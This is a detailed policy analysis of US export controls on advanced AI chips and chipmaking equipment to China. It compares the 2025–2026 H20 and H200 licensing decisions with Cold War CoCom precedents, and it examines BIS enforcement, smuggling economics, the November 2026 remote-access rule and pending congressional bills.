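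### CoCom and the China list

The Western allies had the same quarrel during the Cold War. From January 1950 to March 1994, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) met in Paris to decide which goods its members would keep from communist countries. It eventually had 17 members, including the United States, Japan, Australia and every NATO country except Iceland. Members agreed on common lists without a treaty and enforced them under their own laws. Any member could veto adding an item, removing one or approving an exceptional sale.

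After China entered the Korean War, CoCom's members accepted stricter limits on trade with China than with the Soviet Union, and in 1952 they set up a sister body, ChinCom, to manage them. The difference grew in 1954, when CoCom shortened its Soviet list but left the Chinese one alone. By then, British companies could lawfully sell some 200 items to the Soviet Union that they could not sell to China. British ministers thought this made little sense, because China could get the same goods through the Soviet Union. British exporters and the colonies of Hong Kong and Malaya also wanted the trade.

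In 1956 Britain announced that it would make more use of the exceptions that the rules allowed for sales to China. It then spent the spring of 1957 negotiating with the United States, which offered to shorten the China list but insisted that it stay longer than the Soviet list. On 30 May 1957 Selwyn Lloyd, the foreign secretary, told the House of Commons that Britain would apply the Soviet list to China as well. Most other members, including West Germany and Japan, followed within months.

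This was a fast cascade among allies, but the United States had not set it off by loosening its own controls. Washington had banned practically all American trade with China since December 1950, and it kept the ban until the Nixon administration relaxed it between 1969 and 1971. American exporters were giving up far more than British ones, yet their example did not persuade Britain to keep the extra restrictions. This counts against the view that American sacrifice in 2022 was what secured allied support, and against the view that American sales in 2025 would be enough to lose it. Britain dropped the extra restrictions because it thought they were useless and costly. *Foreign Relations of the United States*, the State Department's published records, shows that President Eisenhower had doubts about them too.

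The collapse was also partial. Britain and the countries that followed it dropped the controls they no longer believed in, but they stayed in CoCom and kept the Soviet list, which they still supported.

### Exceptions during détente

The 1970s are a closer parallel to the H20 and H200, because this time the United States was the country asking to sell. Under CoCom's exceptions procedure, a member could apply to export a listed item to a particular civilian buyer. The application had to describe the goods and their use, and the sale went ahead only if no other member objected. As relations with Moscow improved, members applied much more often. By the late 1970s the United States used the procedure more than any other member.

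Michael Mastanduno's *Economic Containment* (1992), a history of American policy in CoCom, argues that the United States damaged the committee during détente by seeking exceptions for its own exporters while its slow and demanding reviews held up other members' applications. In his account, CoCom depended on American leadership, and the United States could lead only if it showed at least as much restraint as it asked of others. The allies concluded that Washington was using a security system for commercial advantage, and they became less careful themselves. This is Kaushik's argument applied to an earlier period, supported by evidence of how governments behaved.

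The number of American applications is imperfect evidence, because many exceptions were for computers, which American companies dominated. The United States would have applied often even if it had been as strict as everyone else. Détente also gave every member a reason to trade more. West European governments wanted better relations with Moscow for their own sake, and would probably have relaxed their controls somewhat whatever Washington did.

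Events after 1979 are harder to reconcile with the idea that lost credibility cannot be regained. The Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979. President Carter halted American high-technology licences and asked CoCom to stop approving exceptions for Soviet buyers. The United States had used the exceptions procedure more than any other member, but its allies agreed within months because they shared its alarm at the invasion. The "no exceptions" policy lasted until 1989.

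The allies resisted American proposals that went beyond the agreement, including one for prior consultation on large industrial projects. After the United States tightened its rules, the American company Armco had to give up a contract for a Soviet steel plant, and the French company Creusot-Loire took it over. Kessler complained about this kind of backfilling in 2025.

In 1982 America's European allies cited American sales to justify their own. President Reagan had lifted the embargo on grain exports to the Soviet Union in April 1981 to please American farmers. In June 1982 he extended American sanctions to European companies supplying equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline, including firms that used American technology under licence. European leaders asked why their workers should lose orders while American farmers kept theirs. Britain, France, Italy and West Germany told their companies to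 honour the contracts, and Reagan withdrew the sanctions in November.

The Europeans also defied Washington because they wanted the gas and rejected the claim that American law could govern companies on their soil, and these reasons may have mattered more than grain. Dutch ministers raised the same legal objection in 2026. But the unequal treatment in 1982 gave European governments an argument that their voters could easily understand, just as Washington was asking for a large new sacrifice. If Nvidia's sales ever seriously damage the equipment controls, it will probably be through a similar dispute. By December 2026 Congress was considering a demand for this kind of sacrifice, but Nvidia had stopped shipping H200s to China, which weakened the comparison.

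CoCom's members still agreed in 1984 on stricter controls for computers and telecommunications equipment, two years after several of them had openly defied the United States.

### From a veto in Paris to American law

CoCom was also informal, because no treaty bound its members, but it had a common list, regular meetings and a rule for making decisions. The 2023 understanding among Washington, The Hague and Tokyo has no published list and no committee that outsiders know of. The largest practical difference is that allies now have no veto. Under CoCom, an American company needed the consent of France and Japan to sell a listed computer to Moscow, whereas Trump could allow exports of the H20 and the H200 in 2025 and 2026 without any ally's consent. The United States can therefore loosen its controls faster than it could during détente, and its allies have no formal means of objecting.

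The veto also protected the controls in a way that nothing does now. Removing an item from the common list required unanimity, so one strict government could keep it there, and a member that wanted to sell it anyway had to break publicly with the others, as Britain did. Today a Dutch minister can approve a doubtful licence or refuse to tighten a rule without a vote or an announcement. CSIS noted in 2023 that the Dutch government might never publish some changes in its licensing policy. Allied cooperation could weaken for some time before outsiders noticed.

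However, Washington has stronger legal means than it had in 1957, when Britain abandoned the China list. It claimed authority over some foreign goods during the Cold War, but its allies could make most of what China wanted without American parts. Modern lithography machines contain chips made with American tools, and McGuire thinks a foreign company would find it nearly impossible to avoid the rule by redesigning its products. If the Netherlands abandoned its controls, BIS could end the Dutch exemption and require American licences for ASML's exports. ASML would then have to comply or risk losing access to American components and customers.

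The two periods differ less in practice than in law, because the United States still has to decide whether to use its power. In 1982 it tried and gave up after five months. The Netherlands has little leverage apart from ASML, which American chipmakers cannot do without. Legal authority over exports also does not replace the voluntary help of Dutch officials. In June 2026, after reports that one of ASML's most advanced machines had reached China, which the company denied, Sjoerdsma said that his government was already working closely with the United States to keep technology out of the wrong hands. He said this work "does not rely on coercion".

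## Exceptions, licences and limits that wear down

An export control can also weaken without a demand from Beijing or a complaint from an ally. Its threshold may leave out a feature that matters, officials may grant exceptions, and exporters' compliance with the terms may go unchecked. The control on finished AI chips has had all three problems since 2022.

### Designing a chip to fit the limit

Chip designers can see from a performance threshold exactly what to reduce. Nvidia got under the 2022 limits by slowing only the links between chips on the A800 and H800. Slower links hinder training, when thousands of chips constantly exchange results, but engineers can reorganise the work so that the chips exchange less. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 and R1 models largely on H800s and H20s, according to IFP. The H800 was on the market for nearly seven months before BIS closed the gap.

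The October 2023 thresholds counted only computing power, and this time Nvidia gave up most of it. The H20 has about a seventh of the H100's computing power but reads 4.0 terabytes a second from memory, compared with the H100's 3.35. IFP reports that the H20 is 20% faster than the H100 at inference. The memory alone would account for almost all of that:

4.0 ÷ 3.35 ≈ 1.19

The badly drawn limit that allowed H20 sales has so far let far more memory bandwidth into China than the H200 concession has. BIS took 18 months to act on the H20. By then, in April 2025, IFP estimated that roughly 1 million were already in China, and three Chinese companies had ordered 1.3 million more for over $16 billion. The chips already in China had the computing power of only about 150,000 H200s but the memory bandwidth of more than 830,000, over nine times the bandwidth of the H200s Nvidia sold under licence in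 autumn 2026.

IFP proposed two fixes. BIS could restrict any data-centre chip packaged with HBM that would need a licence if exported separately, or it could add memory bandwidth to the thresholds. The January 2026 rule uses bandwidth, but only to decide which chips qualify for case-by-case review. IFP's first option would have tied the chip rule directly to the memory rule and covered almost every modern accelerator.

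BIS set the 2026 limits to fit chips that already existed. The MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900 by AMD's published figures, just under the ceiling of 21,000. The rule's summary also restricts it to chips already on sale in the United States. The operative text does not repeat that condition, but its volume cap has a similar effect. The cap would be zero for a chip made only for China, so Nvidia cannot use the rule to sell another China-only chip like the H20.

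### Why a percentage cut wears off

Trump's suggestion of August 2025, a Blackwell chip with 30% to 50% less performance, works differently from a fixed threshold. Suppose a new chip is g times as powerful as an old one and the exporter removes a share c of its performance. The export version then has

g × (1 − c)

times the power of the old chip, and it remains ahead unless c is greater than 1 − 1/g. Nvidia's B200 is about 2.3 times as powerful as the H200, so it would take a cut of a little over 56% to bring it below the H200.

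| Chip | Full TPP | After a 50% cut | After a 30% cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 18,000 | 25,000 |
| Nvidia's most powerful chip in Del Sozzo and colleagues' comparison | 56,000 | 28,000 | 39,000 |

All four reduced versions have a higher TPP than the H200, at 15,800, and three exceed the January 2026 ceiling. Even the weakest has nearly four times the TPP of 4,800 at which a chip needs a licence. Nvidia would have to cut the B200's TPP by 87% to get under that threshold.

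A limit set as a percentage of the newest chip's performance also rises with each generation. If Washington always allows half of that performance, Chinese buyers stay one doubling behind for as long as the policy lasts, whereas under a fixed limit they fall further behind every year. *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, argues that the American lead also widens if American computing power keeps tripling each year while the quantity of exports to China stays fixed. CNAS doubts that it will stay fixed, because it expects chipmakers to use the H200 decision to seek permission to sell better chips.

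### Who can check the January 2026 conditions?

To qualify for case-by-case review, a chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The exporter must also certify that a list of other conditions is met. The Bureau of Industry and Security says it will "routinely confirm" the relevant parts of the certification, "using any methods it deems appropriate".

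| Condition | Who supplies the evidence | Can BIS check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Performance below both limits | An independent American laboratory | Yes, before export |
| Exports to China no more than half of American sales | The exporter | Mostly, from sales and customs records |
| No delay to American orders and no diverted foundry capacity | The exporter | Only in part |
| No military users, including remote ones | The exporter, relying on the Chinese buyer | Rarely |
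| Physical security, and limits on sharing trained models | The exporter, relying on the Chinese buyer | Rarely |

The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States and no financial stake in the sale. It chooses a sample from each batch and does not have to test every chip. The procedure is sound, but the result was hardly in doubt because the H200 is a standard product with published specifications. CNAS points out that testing also provides a reason to bring the chips into the United States, where the 25% import tariff may get round the Constitution's ban on taxing exports.

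The volume cap is also easy to check, but it is very loose, because it counts American sales since the product's launch. CNAS estimates that Nvidia had sold 2 million H200s, 85% of them to American customers:

2,000,000 × 0.85 × 0.5 = 850,000

A cap set at half of current sales would have been only 11,500 chips, since Nvidia's recorded sales of H100s and H200s in the last quarter of 2025 came to 23,000. With AMD's chip included, CNAS puts the cap at 890,000 H200-equivalents, which it described as about twice China's likely production in 2026. Epoch AI later estimated 880,000 for Huawei alone, so the cap now looks about equal to Chinese production. The cap would rise to 2.3 million if BIS licensed every chip below the limits, including the H100.

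The promise not to delay American orders is harder to judge because an official would have to know what TSMC would otherwise have made with the same production capacity. Nvidia and TSMC have that information, and BIS can demand some of it, but the rule allows for "normal lead times", which leaves room for argument. CNAS considers the condition impossible to meet credibly while memory and advanced chip production are sold out, but that is too sweeping because Nvidia already had H200s in stock.

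Once the chips are in China, BIS must rely mostly on what the buyers say. The exporter collects the buyers' customer-screening procedures and a list of remote users from China and other restricted countries. CNAS thinks it unrealistic to expect Alibaba to screen out customers against the wishes of the Communist Party. It also cites CSET research that found nearly three-quarters of the companies winning multiple AI contracts from the Chinese military were civilian firms with no reported state ownership, so a buyer's ownership reveals little about whom it works for.

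A buyer that rents out computing power also needs BIS's approval to give the weights (learned parameters) of a model trained on the chips to any user the licence does not name. Chinese developers often publish their models' weights, but read literally, this condition would stop a cloud company such as Alibaba from doing so for a model trained on these chips. BIS could easily see that a company had published a model, but it would struggle to prove which chips the model was trained on.

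Conditions that BIS cannot check still have some force, because an exporter risks a large penalty for knowingly making a false certification. This threat is a better deterrent against false claims about Nvidia's own orders than about its customers, since Nvidia could unknowingly pass on a customer's false statement. BIS appears to have expected little extra paperwork. It forecast 100 more applications a year and 28.3 more hours of form-filling in total, or about 17 minutes per application. Agencies calculate such figures by formula, but 17 minutes is a short time in which to show that an export won't disrupt global foundry capacity.

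### What BIS approved

Licensing records are normally confidential, but the House Foreign Affairs Committee used a power in the Export Control Reform Act to publish some of them on 19 November 2026. According to J News Network's *House panel releases records* (2026), they show that by 11 May BIS had approved 21 applications, marked "Approved, not shipped", covering 879,868 of the 3,444,160 chips requested.

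BIS had therefore approved about a quarter of what companies asked for. In December 2025, before the rule existed, Nvidia applied to sell 445,000 H200s to Tencent alone, more than half of CNAS's estimate of the H200 cap for all of China. BIS approved 75,000 Nvidia chips for Tencent, plus 75,000 AMD chips for a Tencent subsidiary. That figure recurs throughout the records, and The Next Web's *US clears H200 sales to 10 Chinese firms* (2026) describes it as the maximum for each licence. The rule contains no per-licence limit, so BIS was using its discretion to be stricter than the text required.

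BIS may have been more generous to AMD. CNAS cites an Epoch AI estimate that AMD's total MI325X sales equalled the computing power of 97,000 H200s. One MI325X is worth about 1.3 H200s, so AMD sold roughly 73,000 chips. Even if American customers bought them all, the 50% cap would allow about 37,000 to be exported. The approvals that EconoTimes lists include at least 225,000 AMD chips, about six times as many. This does not prove that BIS broke its own rule. Epoch AI may have underestimated AMD's sales. The cap also applies to chips exported, not chips approved, so BIS could approve more and stop shipments at the limit. Without the committee's disclosure, outsiders could not have asked whether BIS had broken its rule.

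The records also show that the ban on military users excludes little. The approved buyers include Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and BYD, which are on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. The January rule uses the export regulations' definition of a military user, so being on the Pentagon's list does not disqualify a buyer. Some of the approved companies were added to the list only after they had their licences, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). BIS kept approving buyers after May. Those approved in July included a unit of the telecoms company ZTE, as Shepardson and Freifeld reported for Reuters.

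BIS had used its discretion widely long before it licensed AI chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee complained in *McCaul Shares Updated Data on Tech Transferred to Blacklisted Chinese Companies* that BIS had approved more than $23 billion of licences for blacklisted Chinese companies. According to Export Compliance Daily (2024), BIS said the growing number of China-related applications was mostly for less sensitive commercial items. That is plausible, because an Entity List licence can cover ordinary parts as well as advanced ones. Still, the Entity List has never been a complete ban, and companies could get licences to sell to listed firms well before the H20 deal.

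### The supercomputer rule

Some controls depend on what the buyer does with a product. Since October 2022, exporters have needed a licence for many chips that fall below the performance thresholds if they know the chips will go into a Chinese supercomputer. The regulations define a supercomputer as a system that can perform at least 200 petaflops on 32-bit numbers, or 100 on 64-bit numbers, within 41,600 cubic feet. (A petaflop is a million billion operations a second.)

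IFP calculated in April 2025 that about 2,700 H20s in one place would reach that limit. To use their 1.3 million new chips lawfully, the three Chinese buyers would have needed around 500 separate data centres, each below the limit. This was very unlikely, because AI companies gain a great deal from putting chips together. IFP also argued that Tencent had probably broken the rule already. Tencent would have needed at least four months to train its Hunyuan-Large model within the limit, and DeepSeek took about that long to train a similar model on a cluster that probably exceeded it. The evidence is indirect, because Tencent had not disclosed how long its training took.

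Exporters count as knowing about a use if they have good reason to believe it will happen, and they must investigate warning signs. But the rule did not stop the export of the first million H20s. It worked only after BIS wrote to Nvidia that April, removing any doubt about what the company knew. Shortly after IFP published its argument, Nvidia disclosed that the government had cited the supercomputer restrictions.

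This restriction now barely limits the companies that hold H200 licences. An H200 has nearly seven times the H20's computing power, so about 400 of them make a supercomputer, and one licence can cover 75,000. BIS cannot approve such a sale and also expect the buyer to stay below the limit. The January rule therefore also allows case-by-case review of chips that meet the new conditions under the section of the regulations that contains the supercomputer rule. In this case, loosening the chip control did lead BIS to loosen another provision. The same section restricts chipmaking equipment, but the change applies only to the chips.

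### Do legal sales help smugglers?

Legal sales could make smuggling less profitable or make it harder to detect. A smuggler's expected profit on each chip is

street price − purchase cost − (chance of detection × penalty)

In an invented example, the street price is $60,000, the smuggler's cost is $35,000, the chance of detection is 5% and the penalty is $200,000, so the expected profit is $15,000. If legal sales reduce the street price to $50,000 and the chance of detection to 2%, profit falls to $11,000. If the chance of detection falls to 2% but the street price falls only to $58,000, profit rises to $19,000. Legal sales therefore discourage smuggling only if there are enough of them for the fall in price to outweigh the lower chance of detection.

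The price of an H200 server in mainland China roughly tripled in the year to October 2026, even though licensed deliveries had begun. Beijing's import limits kept chips scarce, so smugglers had more to gain than before. The H200 licences could have reduced the motive to smuggle Blackwell chips only by giving some buyers an acceptable substitute.

Violations have probably become harder to detect. When Nvidia had no licensed deliveries, an H200 in a Chinese data centre was almost proof of a violation. Now an investigator has to match the chip to a licence and a named buyer. Around 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong in early November, which also made diversion to the mainland an obvious risk. The House committee said that Nvidia's applications named three firms that public reports had linked to a risk of diversion, but the records do not show that any of the three smuggled chips.

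Software that reports a chip's location would help, but Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, say that Nvidia's version seems to work only on Blackwell chips. They say early systems are accurate to within a few hundred miles, which is not enough to tell a warehouse in Hong Kong from a data centre in Guangzhou. They also expect buyers to move between legal chips, rented computing power and smuggling as the rules change. If Washington restricts remote access, companies that used to rent may look for hardware instead, increasing demand for smuggled chips. If H200s are plentiful, those companies may buy them. These predictions are based on reasoning without measurements, as is most of the argument on both sides.

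Smuggling is a current problem. American authorities arrested the owner of a technology firm in 2026 over an alleged $300 million scheme to smuggle AI servers, according to a headline in Martin (2026), *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Resigns, CFO Colette Kress Named Interim Leader*. By late November, lawmakers and state officials were asking whether Nvidia itself had evaded the export rules, according to CBS News' *A look at the investigations involving Nvidia, Jensen Huang and Megaspeed* (2026). California's attorney general had subpoenaed the company.

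BIS has limited means to deal with this. In January 2026 Congress was preparing to give it $235 million, according to Axios' *GOP effort to thwart chip sales to China gains steam* (2026). That is well under half of the roughly $600 million the government may have collected on a single quarter's H200 sales. In July, Kessler defended a request for another $215 million and called his enforcement unit overburdened, according to Legis1. The bureau has also confused exporters about what it enforces. In May 2025 it said it would not enforce certain newer rules on computing chips. A year later it had to explain that a separate requirement from 2023 still applied, according to Greenberg Traurig's *‘Enforcement Pause’ Has Limits* (2026). That requirement makes exporters get a licence to send advanced chips to a Chinese company's subsidiary anywhere in the world. The guidance from the Bureau of Industry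 and Security (2026) let legitimate data-centre operators keep using chips they already had, "until further notice".

### The case for exceptions

The Bureau of Industry and Security (2024) has defended licensing by arguing that American interests are "sometimes better advanced by allowing an export than by barring it". It gives the example of foreign availability, the principle behind the sliding scale. Congress has required officials to consider foreign availability since 1969. The argument is weak for the H200, because Huawei had no chip as good.

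Licensing also gives the government information. Nvidia did not have to tell BIS who was buying its first million H20s, but for the H200 it had to name buyers, quantities and intermediaries, so Congress could check the buyers and intermediaries for suspicious firms. Even a poorly enforced licence can therefore be better than a threshold that lets a chip through without any record.

Exceptions may also help a rule survive politically, though the few cases so far are weak evidence. The waivers for Samsung and SK Hynix made the equipment controls easier for South Korea to accept. The HBM rule, which has a narrow exception for packaging, had lasted two years by December 2026. The 2025 H20 ban had no exceptions and lasted three months, but the trade war is a better explanation for its end than the lack of exceptions.

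BIS can reverse its decisions very quickly. It stopped H20 exports with a letter, and it put the January rule into effect without the usual notice and public comment, so it could withdraw the rule in the same way. CNAS treats this flexibility as a weakness, because the administration can just as easily approve exports above its own limits. Reversal affects only future sales, so the roughly 89,000 H200s that Nvidia sold in autumn 2026 will keep working.

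### What could spread to memory and equipment

Designing memory to stay just within the export limit offers little benefit. A stack covering 110 square millimetres would escape the HBM control only at 220 gigabytes a second or less, about half the speed of the stacks in Huawei's 910C. Eight such stacks would provide at most 1.76 terabytes a second, hardly more than Huawei already gets from the memory in its 950PR. The equipment controls are more vulnerable to workarounds, since Chinese factories already use older bonding and lithography machines for work that the controls are meant to prevent. They did so before the H20 and H200 decisions and would have continued without them.

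Washington could more easily extend case-by-case licensing to equipment. The regulations already allow it for some machines if an unrestricted foreign product does the same job, so better Japanese or Chinese tools could loosen the review without any new concession. Toolmakers could also offer certifications like Nvidia's, and some would be easier to check because a lithography machine stays in one factory and needs regular visits from its maker's engineers. Washington could also partly reverse a sale by cutting off parts and servicing if its allies did the same, but until then the machine would produce chips that no licence covers.

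Licensing HBM on the same terms would make much less sense. Buyers put loose stacks into processors soon after delivery, and BIS could not then track or disable them. Even the January rule's cap would not work, because most HBM goes to packaging plants in Asia and American customers buy few loose stacks. The approval of large volumes for Nvidia and AMD gives memory makers and toolmakers no legal right to similar treatment.

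Enforcement is the one weakness all the controls already share. The same bureau reviews H200 applications, traces equipment sold to Chinese chipmakers and investigates foundry orders placed through front companies. If officials spend more time on Nvidia's certifications, they have less for the other work, even if the memory and equipment rules stay the same. Nobody has measured how much time the chip licences take, but by Kessler's own account the enforcement unit has little to spare.

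## What happened to the other controls after each concession

Between mid-July 2025, when Washington reversed the H20 ban, and 9 December 2026, the chip concessions directly loosened only one other provision, the rule on Chinese supercomputers. Officials left most of the remaining controls unchanged, held back some measures and tightened others.

The table lists what followed each concession. "Remote access" means renting computing power in a data centre abroad, and "frozen" means officials prepared or published a measure and then held it back. The H20 rows end on 8 December 2025, when Trump announced the H200 decision.

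| After | Control | What followed | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | HBM | Beijing asked for relief in August 2025, and BIS kept the rule | Unchanged | Dawn, Semafor |
| H20 | Chipmaking equipment | In late August 2025 BIS withdrew the waivers for Korean-owned plants in China | Tightened | Fortune |
| H20 | Foundry access | The checks of January 2025 stayed in force | Unchanged | Morrison Foerster |
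| H20 | Company listings | BIS published the Affiliates Rule on 30 September 2025 and suspended it on 10 November | Tightened, then frozen | Transport Topics |
| H20 | Remote access | BIS issued no new rule | Unchanged | Morrison Foerster |
| H200 | Supercomputers | On 15 January 2026 BIS opened case-by-case review for chips that meet the H200 conditions | Loosened | BIS |
| H200 | HBM | The restriction still applied in December 2026 | Unchanged | EconoTimes |
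| H200 | Chipmaking equipment | BIS kept its rules and penalised Applied Materials in February 2026 | Unchanged | Arnold & Porter |
| H200 | Foundry access | On 19 November 2026 BIS narrowed the ways to clear a chip | Tightened | Morrison Foerster |
| H200 | Company listings | BIS added no names from October 2025 to mid-June 2026 and kept the Affiliates Rule suspended | Frozen | Malay Mail, BIS |
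| H200 | Remote access | On 19 November 2026 BIS introduced a licence requirement | Tightened | Morrison Foerster |

In eight of the eleven rows, officials either left the control alone or tightened it. Suppose each concession had given every one of those controls an independent, even chance of being loosened. The probability that all eight would escape is then

0.5⁸ ≈ 0.4%

If the chance was only one in five, the probability of this record is 0.8⁸, or about 17%. The record is therefore good evidence against a fast cascade but poor evidence against a slow one. It is also weaker evidence than these figures imply, because the same few officials decide on all the controls, so the outcomes are not independent.

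### Concession, truce or earlier plans?

BIS changed the supercomputer rule because of the H200 decision, and did so in the same document. The change is better described as part of that concession than as a separate consequence of it, and it covers only the chips that BIS had already decided to license.

The truce best explains the two frozen rows, since officials held back measures against drone makers as well as chip companies. The H20 reversal may have contributed indirectly, if Beijing pressed harder in autumn 2025 because pressure seemed to have worked that summer, but public accounts of the talks don't establish whether this happened.

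BIS would probably have withdrawn the Korean waivers regardless of its H20 decision, because it had drafted the withdrawal before then. The truce cannot explain the withdrawal, which came before it and tightened controls rather than loosening them.

The unchanged rows are the hardest to judge, because a concession can also weaken a control by stopping officials from tightening it. If the chip sales had never happened, BIS might have closed the gaps that Grunewald and Akula found in the controls on HBM equipment. Testing this would require a draft rule that officials abandoned after July 2025, and none is publicly known. The closest case is the decision to list the memory maker CXMT, which remains unpublished, but the truce explains that better than the chip sales do.

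The rules on remote access were loosened before the H20 reversal. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which, according to Morrison Foerster, would have set up worldwide licensing for advanced chips and sorted countries into tiers. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it. That was two months before Washington allowed the H20, so the H20 decision cannot have caused the loosening.

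### The rule of 19 November 2026

A Chinese company could not lawfully import Nvidia's Blackwell chips, but it could rent them in Malaysia or Singapore. Tang and Tran, writing about the events of January 2026, called such cloud access "a path of least resistance" for companies that could not buy the hardware. On 16 November 2026, BIS filed a rule to restrict it. The rule took effect three days later as an interim final rule, which applies while the agency collects comments. BIS set a comment deadline of 19 January 2027.

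BIS did not try to regulate renting itself. Under the new rule, a supplier needs a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips anywhere in the world if it knows they will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to certain customers. Those customers are companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, a group that includes China and Hong Kong. "Significant" means more than 12 million units of TPP, added up across all the chips involved. In H200s, the threshold is

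12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

and in the newer B200s it is about 333. A single H200 licence for a buyer in China can cover roughly a hundred times as much. That isn't a contradiction, because the threshold only marks where licensing begins, but it is a low threshold for companies that train large models.

Several provisions make the rule harder to avoid. Operators must count linked data centres as one if the sites share workloads as a unified whole, so they cannot avoid the rule by splitting 2,000 chips among four buildings. A data centre that starts with European customers and later switches to Chinese ones falls under the rule when it switches, even if its owner had no part in the original export. The usual exemption for foreign products with only a small share of American content does not apply. Data centres that were already serving Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days,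 until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence.

The main exception covers recommendation systems for online shops and social media (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). It could matter a great deal to a company like ByteDance, which needs computing power both to recommend videos and to train language models. A data-centre operator would then have to know whether its customer is recommending videos or training models.

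The rule also requires a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which BIS considers unusually likely routes for diversion. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter files regular reports. Commerce said it would watch for countries that tolerate evasion and named import restrictions and Entity List designations among the possible penalties.

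The rule extends the January 2025 checks by narrowing the ways a foundry can clear an advanced chip ordered by a designer without approved or authorised status. The remaining ways depend on where the designer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters. The control on data centres doesn't cover standalone HBM, because memory stacks aren't rented out on their own.

In the same document, BIS formally rescinded most of the AI Diffusion Rule. It also made claims, which Morrison Foerster calls contestable, about whether earlier remote-access arrangements had been legal.

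The restriction on renting would probably have come even without the H200 decision. The law firm Wiley, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), called the rule "long-awaited", and Congress was already considering a bill on the subject in January 2026, the month BIS opened the way for the H200. Tang and Tran wrote at the time that the combination sent "mixed signals" about what Washington wanted. A truce with Beijing would have discouraged such a rule, which may explain why BIS took eighteen months to replace the rule it had abandoned, but not why the replacement appeared when it did.

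The timing suggests political pressure. BIS acted the week after Jensen Huang resigned from Nvidia, when lawyers were predicting intense congressional scrutiny of how chips reach China. It also said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule, which led a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations to remark, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS", according to Stan. Morrison Foerster says exporters had expected only some of the provisions. Most likely, a rule on remote access was coming in some form, and the political mood in November determined when it was issued and perhaps how broad it was.

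### Three bills in the defence bill

Congress was meanwhile attaching its own restrictions to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual bill that sets US military policy. Congress has passed one every year for more than half a century, so members use it to carry measures that might fail alone. Mike Rogers, who chairs the House Armed Services Committee, published the negotiated text on 8 December 2026 as the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026).

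The bill was not yet law on 9 December. According to *美, 對中 반도체 규제 강화...삼성·SK 中공장은 예외* (홍, 2026), the House could vote that week, and the bill would then need Senate approval and Trump's signature. *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (The Business Times, 2026) described Congress as on track to pass the new controls within days.

The AI Overwatch Act, led by Republican senator Jim Banks, would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. BIS already has a presumption of denial for licenses to export these chips, so the act would mainly stop the president from allowing the sales. The ban might cover the reduced Blackwell chip that Trump suggested in August 2025, depending on where the performance limit falls.

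The H200 would remain eligible for licences. Congress would get 30 days to block licences for advanced chips outside the ban, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). That power would be weaker if Congress had to pass a resolution that the president could veto, because it would then need a two-thirds majority in both houses to stop a sale he wanted.

The negotiated text also directs Commerce to require licences for remote access to AI chips, according to McGuire in Shepardson and Freifeld (2026), *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*. BIS had introduced such a requirement three weeks earlier, but the bill would oblige the government to have one.

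**The Chip Security Act** would address smuggling by directing the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips shipped abroad. Republican Tom Cotton's Senate version would also require exporters to notify the government if a chip had been diverted or tampered with, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026). A similar bill passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee 42–0 in March 2026.

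Tracking would make it easier to tell lawful chips in China from unlawful ones, though probably not among the H200s already delivered, because Nvidia's location software does not seem to support them. Nvidia has begun to move towards tracking on its own, saying on 30 November that companies outside the United States that rent out its chips would have to install tracking software that American auditors could use.

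The MATCH Act, a bill by Republican Senator Pete Ricketts and senators from both parties, would try to close the gaps between American and allied controls on chipmaking equipment. The Commerce and State Departments would first ask allies to adopt matching rules. If a government did not comply within 150 days, the United States would apply its own controls to that country's companies. If Trump signed the bill at the end of December, the deadline would fall around the end of May 2027.

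Negotiators softened the bill in at least two ways. An earlier version would have forbidden companies such as ASML to service restricted machines in China, but the negotiated version allows it with American permission. Under a ban, the immersion machines in Chinese plants would have worn out. The permission requirement lets Washington decide how long they last and gives it something to bargain with.

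The other change protects foreign companies' plants in China. Hong reports that plants that exist when the bill becomes law are exempt if the owner's headquarters and ultimate parent are outside the countries of concern, so Samsung and SK Hynix can keep their factories. They would presumably still need the annual licences that replaced their old waivers. Plants built later would not be exempt.

McGuire said even the softened version would end the use of American technology in exports of several important machines that China can still buy. *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝* (葉, 2026) cites a J.P. Morgan estimate that the proposed controls could cut ASML's 2028 revenue by 10%. China provides about 20% of ASML's sales, so if that share held, the bank expected ASML to lose roughly half its Chinese business. The estimate predates the final text and may not reflect the softer terms.

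The MATCH Act nearly missed the defence bill. On the morning of the day Rogers published the bill's text with the measure included, the Democratic senator Ruben Gallego said it was too broad and might slip into 2027, according to IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026). The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, was about to travel to Washington to argue against it.

### A political backlash

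Loosening one control can lead to stricter rules elsewhere if it angers people who can write them. The three bills look like such a backlash, since Congress took them up while the administration was licensing the H200. In September 2026, Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer accused Trump of having "negotiated away our export controls". A White House spokesman replied that the administration ran the most rigorous export controls in modern history.

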